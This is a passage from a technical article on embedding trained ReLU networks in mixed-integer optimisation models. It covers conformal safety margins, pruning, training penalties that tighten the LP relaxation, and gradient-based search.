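The remedy was one linear constraint that balanced supply and demand within that generator's limits. The answers fell to 271 and 267 MW, which were safe but slightly too cautious because the networks now rejected some operating points that the real grid could handle. Adding known physical laws to the model adds little computation when they are linear, but it removes only the errors that violate those laws.

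The effect is smaller in the oil model. The optimal production was 1.2864 with the shallow networks and 1.3049 with the deep ones, a difference of 1.4%, although every network had an average error below 0.75%. Both results describe the same field, so at least one must be off by about 0.7% or more.

Another remedy is to collect the errors that the solver finds, look up the correct answers and train again. For the sparse network, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis found 1,152 adversarial examples near training points and added them to the training data. Test accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, and the share of test points with a false change of class within 1% fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Each round needs new runs of the real simulation, and the next optimum may depend on an error that no earlier round uncovered.

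### Margins from held-out errors

Conformal constraint learning adds a safety margin with a statistical guarantee. It adapts conformal prediction, which uses errors on data held out from training to estimate how far off a prediction may be.

In the emissions example, suppose the engineer has 99 held-out runs of the plant. For each, she calculates the true emissions minus the network's prediction and sorts the 99 results. If the 90th smallest is 0.08, the model uses the constraint

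o + 0.08 ≤ 0.5

The error on a new run, drawn in the same way as the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, ignoring ties. It is therefore no larger than 0.08 with a probability of at least 90%. This probability holds however poor the network is, because a worse network gets a larger margin. The cheapest settings are now x1 = x2 = 0.42, and the cost rises from 1.5 to 1.74.

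The 90% guarantee applies to random runs, but an optimiser chooses its inputs to minimise cost. If the runs with errors above 0.08 all lie close to the cheapest settings, the plant will exceed the limit every time, even though the guarantee still holds for random runs. A guarantee for the chosen solution requires a further assumption about the errors there. The engineer could instead calibrate the margin on the solutions of many similar problems, though changing the margin also changes those solutions.

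A single margin is also wasteful if the network is much more accurate in some regions than in others. A second model can predict the size of the error at each input, so that the margin varies. The MILP must then encode that model too, which makes it larger.

### Software that writes the constraints

Several packages write the encoding automatically. OMLT works with Pyomo, a Python tool for building optimisation models and passing them to many solvers. PySCIPOpt-ML works with the open-source solver SCIP, and Gurobi Machine Learning works with Gurobi. Each takes a network trained in a common machine-learning library, creates the variables and constraints for its neurons, and connects its inputs and outputs to variables in the user's own model. The reformer study used OMLT to write the big-M constraints.

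The user still has to give finite ranges for the inputs, because the neuron bounds are calculated from them. Networks are usually trained on rescaled data, so the optimisation model needs the same scaling, or it will compare a limit in megawatts with a number between 0 and 1. A package can also write a MILP that no solver will finish solving. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 therefore changes the network before it is embedded.

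### Pruning before embedding

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* compares three ways of shrinking a network. Weight pruning sets the smallest individual weights to zero. Node pruning removes whole neurons, starting with those whose incoming weights are smallest. The third method also removes neurons, but first trains the network with a penalty called structured perspective regularisation (SPR), which pushes all of a neuron's incoming weights towards zero together.

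Removing a neuron removes its binary variable, but removing a weight does so only if the neuron loses all its incoming or all its outgoing weights. A neuron without incoming weights has a constant output, which the modeller can add to the biases of the next layer. In the largest wide network, removing 80% of the weights eliminated only 13% of the binary variables, while removing 80% of the neurons eliminated 78%. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis attribute their own speedup from weight pruning to fewer binary variables, but these figures suggest that tighter bounds and simpler LPs also played a large part.

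Pruning also tightens interval bounds. Setting a weight to zero removes its contribution to the width of a neuron's interval, and a ReLU never widens an interval, so no interval in a later layer can become wider. Retraining the remaining weights could undo this, but in the experiments the intervals stayed narrower. The effect compounds with depth. In the deepest network, which had 20 layers, the average interval was about 10^10 wide before pruning. LP-based bounds would probably remove much of that excess width too, so a modeller who already uses them may gain less from pruning.

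In the main tests, Gurobi minimised the output of networks trained on a two-variable function. Pruning made it 10 to 1,000 times faster for networks with about 10,000 weights and biases. Without pruning, it timed out on most larger networks. It could solve those with about 200,000 weights and biases within two hours after SPR and the removal of 60% of the neurons. To achieve the same result, plain node pruning had to remove 80% of the neurons, and weight pruning had to remove 99% of the weights.

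The loss of accuracy from pruning depended on the size and shape of the network. Before pruning, average errors ranged from 0.3% to 1.9%. Large networks lost little accuracy, but removing 99% of the weights from a small, deep network raised its error by up to 70 percentage points. On the reformer, problems with sufficiently pruned networks were solved in seconds, mostly with errors below 1%. Weight pruning gave most of the best compromises there, while SPR lost some accuracy. Results with the open-source solver HiGHS followed the same pattern.

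Pruning and retraining also take time. If a company will solve its model only once, light pruning or none usually gives the shortest total time. Heavy pruning saves time overall when the company solves the model repeatedly.

### Training for a tight relaxation

Tsay instead changes what the network learns from the start. Training normally minimises the prediction error. His method adds a penalty, multiplied by a small weight λ, for properties that slow the solver down:

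- Bound width is the average of u − l over all neurons, with bounds from interval arithmetic.
- Distance to stability is the average of the smaller of −l and u over all neurons, counting stable neurons as 0.
- The LP gap is the difference between the network's true output at a training input and the lowest or highest output that the relaxation allows there.

In the example network, both neurons have bounds of −2 and 2, so the average bound width is 4 and the average distance to stability is 2. At the centre of the square, the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 2. The true output is 0, so the LP gap is 0 for minimisation and 2 for maximisation.

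Training requires the derivative of each penalty with respect to the weights. For the first two penalties, standard software can differentiate the interval formulas. For the LP gap, an LP solver supplies dual values, which measure how fast the optimum changes as each constraint shifts. A neuron's dual value is the derivative of the LP optimum with respect to its bias. The derivative with respect to the weight from an earlier neuron is this dual value multiplied by the earlier neuron's relaxed output. This calculation treats l and u as constants, although they also depend on the weights. Adding the bound-width penalty roughly compensates for this.

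The table shows results for networks with five layers of 25 neurons and λ = 0.0001. The first three columns of numbers refer to a function with many local minima. Test error (mean squared error) and training time are averages over three functions and are given relative to ordinary training.

| Penalty | Unstable neurons | LP gap | Solve time (seconds) | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
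| None | 125 | 778 | over 1,800 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 regularisation | 123 | 89 | 1,304 | 33 | 1.7 |
| Bound width | 99 | 8.5 | 470 | 0.78 | 2.5 |
| Distance to stability | 101 | 12.7 | 492 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| LP gap | 125 | 0.02 | 592 | 0.90 | 10.9 |
| Bound width and LP gap | 100 | 0.00 | 2.5 | 0.89 | 10.3 |

The LP-gap penalty almost closed the LP gap but left every neuron unstable, so the solver still had to branch on many binary variables. The bound-width penalty stabilised a fifth of the neurons but left a larger gap. Together they reduced the solve time far more than either did alone. Using both added roughly 1,000 seconds to the average ordinary training time of about 108 seconds, which was less than the time saved on a single solve.

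These gains came without a loss of average accuracy, but only at this low setting. With λ a hundred times larger, the combined penalty multiplied the test error by 43 on average. Solves then took hundredths of a second, but the networks no longer fit the function well. The user therefore has to tune λ, and should check the quality of the optimum as well as the test error. Tsay flags networks whose optimum is at least 5% worse than that of the network trained without a penalty.

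L1 regularisation looks much worse here than in the experiments by Plate and colleagues, where moderate penalties sometimes improved accuracy. Tsay's L1 penalty sums all the weights, while his other penalties are averages, so the same λ penalises the weights much more strongly under L1. The table is therefore not a fair test of L1, although Tsay also found that on larger networks, L1 left the problems harder to solve than the new penalties did.

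### Fewer linear pieces

Reducing the number of linear regions, the pieces of the input space on which the network is a single linear function, also simplifies the search. The L1 regularisation that shortened solve times for Plate and colleagues also reduced the number of regions, and node pruning has a similar effect.

Using fewer linear pieces makes the approximation coarser wherever the real process curves. For example, interpolating x² between 0 and 1 with k equal pieces gives a largest error of 1/(4k²). Eight pieces give an error of about 0.004 and four pieces about 0.016, so halving the number of pieces quadruples the error. The loss of accuracy is small for a process that is nearly linear.

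Architecture also affects how hard the optimisation model is to solve. Deep networks can produce many regions from few weights, which helps them fit data. In the oil model, the deep riser networks had 1,801 weights and biases and the shallow ones 2,851, with similar accuracy, but the deep version was much harder to solve. In the pruning experiments, wide networks with two hidden layers also had the shortest solve times, so a shallow network is a sensible first choice.

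### Searching without a proof

If the network is too large for any of these methods, the user can give up the proof of optimality and use a gradient-based search. The search starts from some input, calculates the gradient of the objective with respect to that input, and repeatedly takes a short step in the direction that improves the objective fastest. It handles constraints by adding a penalty for breaking them or by moving back into the allowed region. Each step takes little more computation than running the network forwards and backwards, so the method works on networks with millions of weights.

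The search may stop at a local optimum, as Sherlock's climb did at 0.5 when the true maximum was 1. Starting from many inputs makes this less likely but doesn't bound how much better the true optimum is. Discrete decisions are another difficulty. In the oil model, each of the eight wells has three options, giving 6,561 combinations, and a gradient can't be used to choose which well to switch off. A MILP solver handles these decisions together with the networks.

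Pham and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2025, which *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* summarises as a surrogate within a surrogate. They prune a copy of the network, optimise over the copy with a MILP solver, and use the solution as a candidate for the original. Running the candidate through the original network gives that network's prediction for it, but the solver's bound applies only to the copy, so the original may have a better solution. They found that skipping retraining after pruning was often worthwhile, since the copy only has to lead the solver to good inputs.
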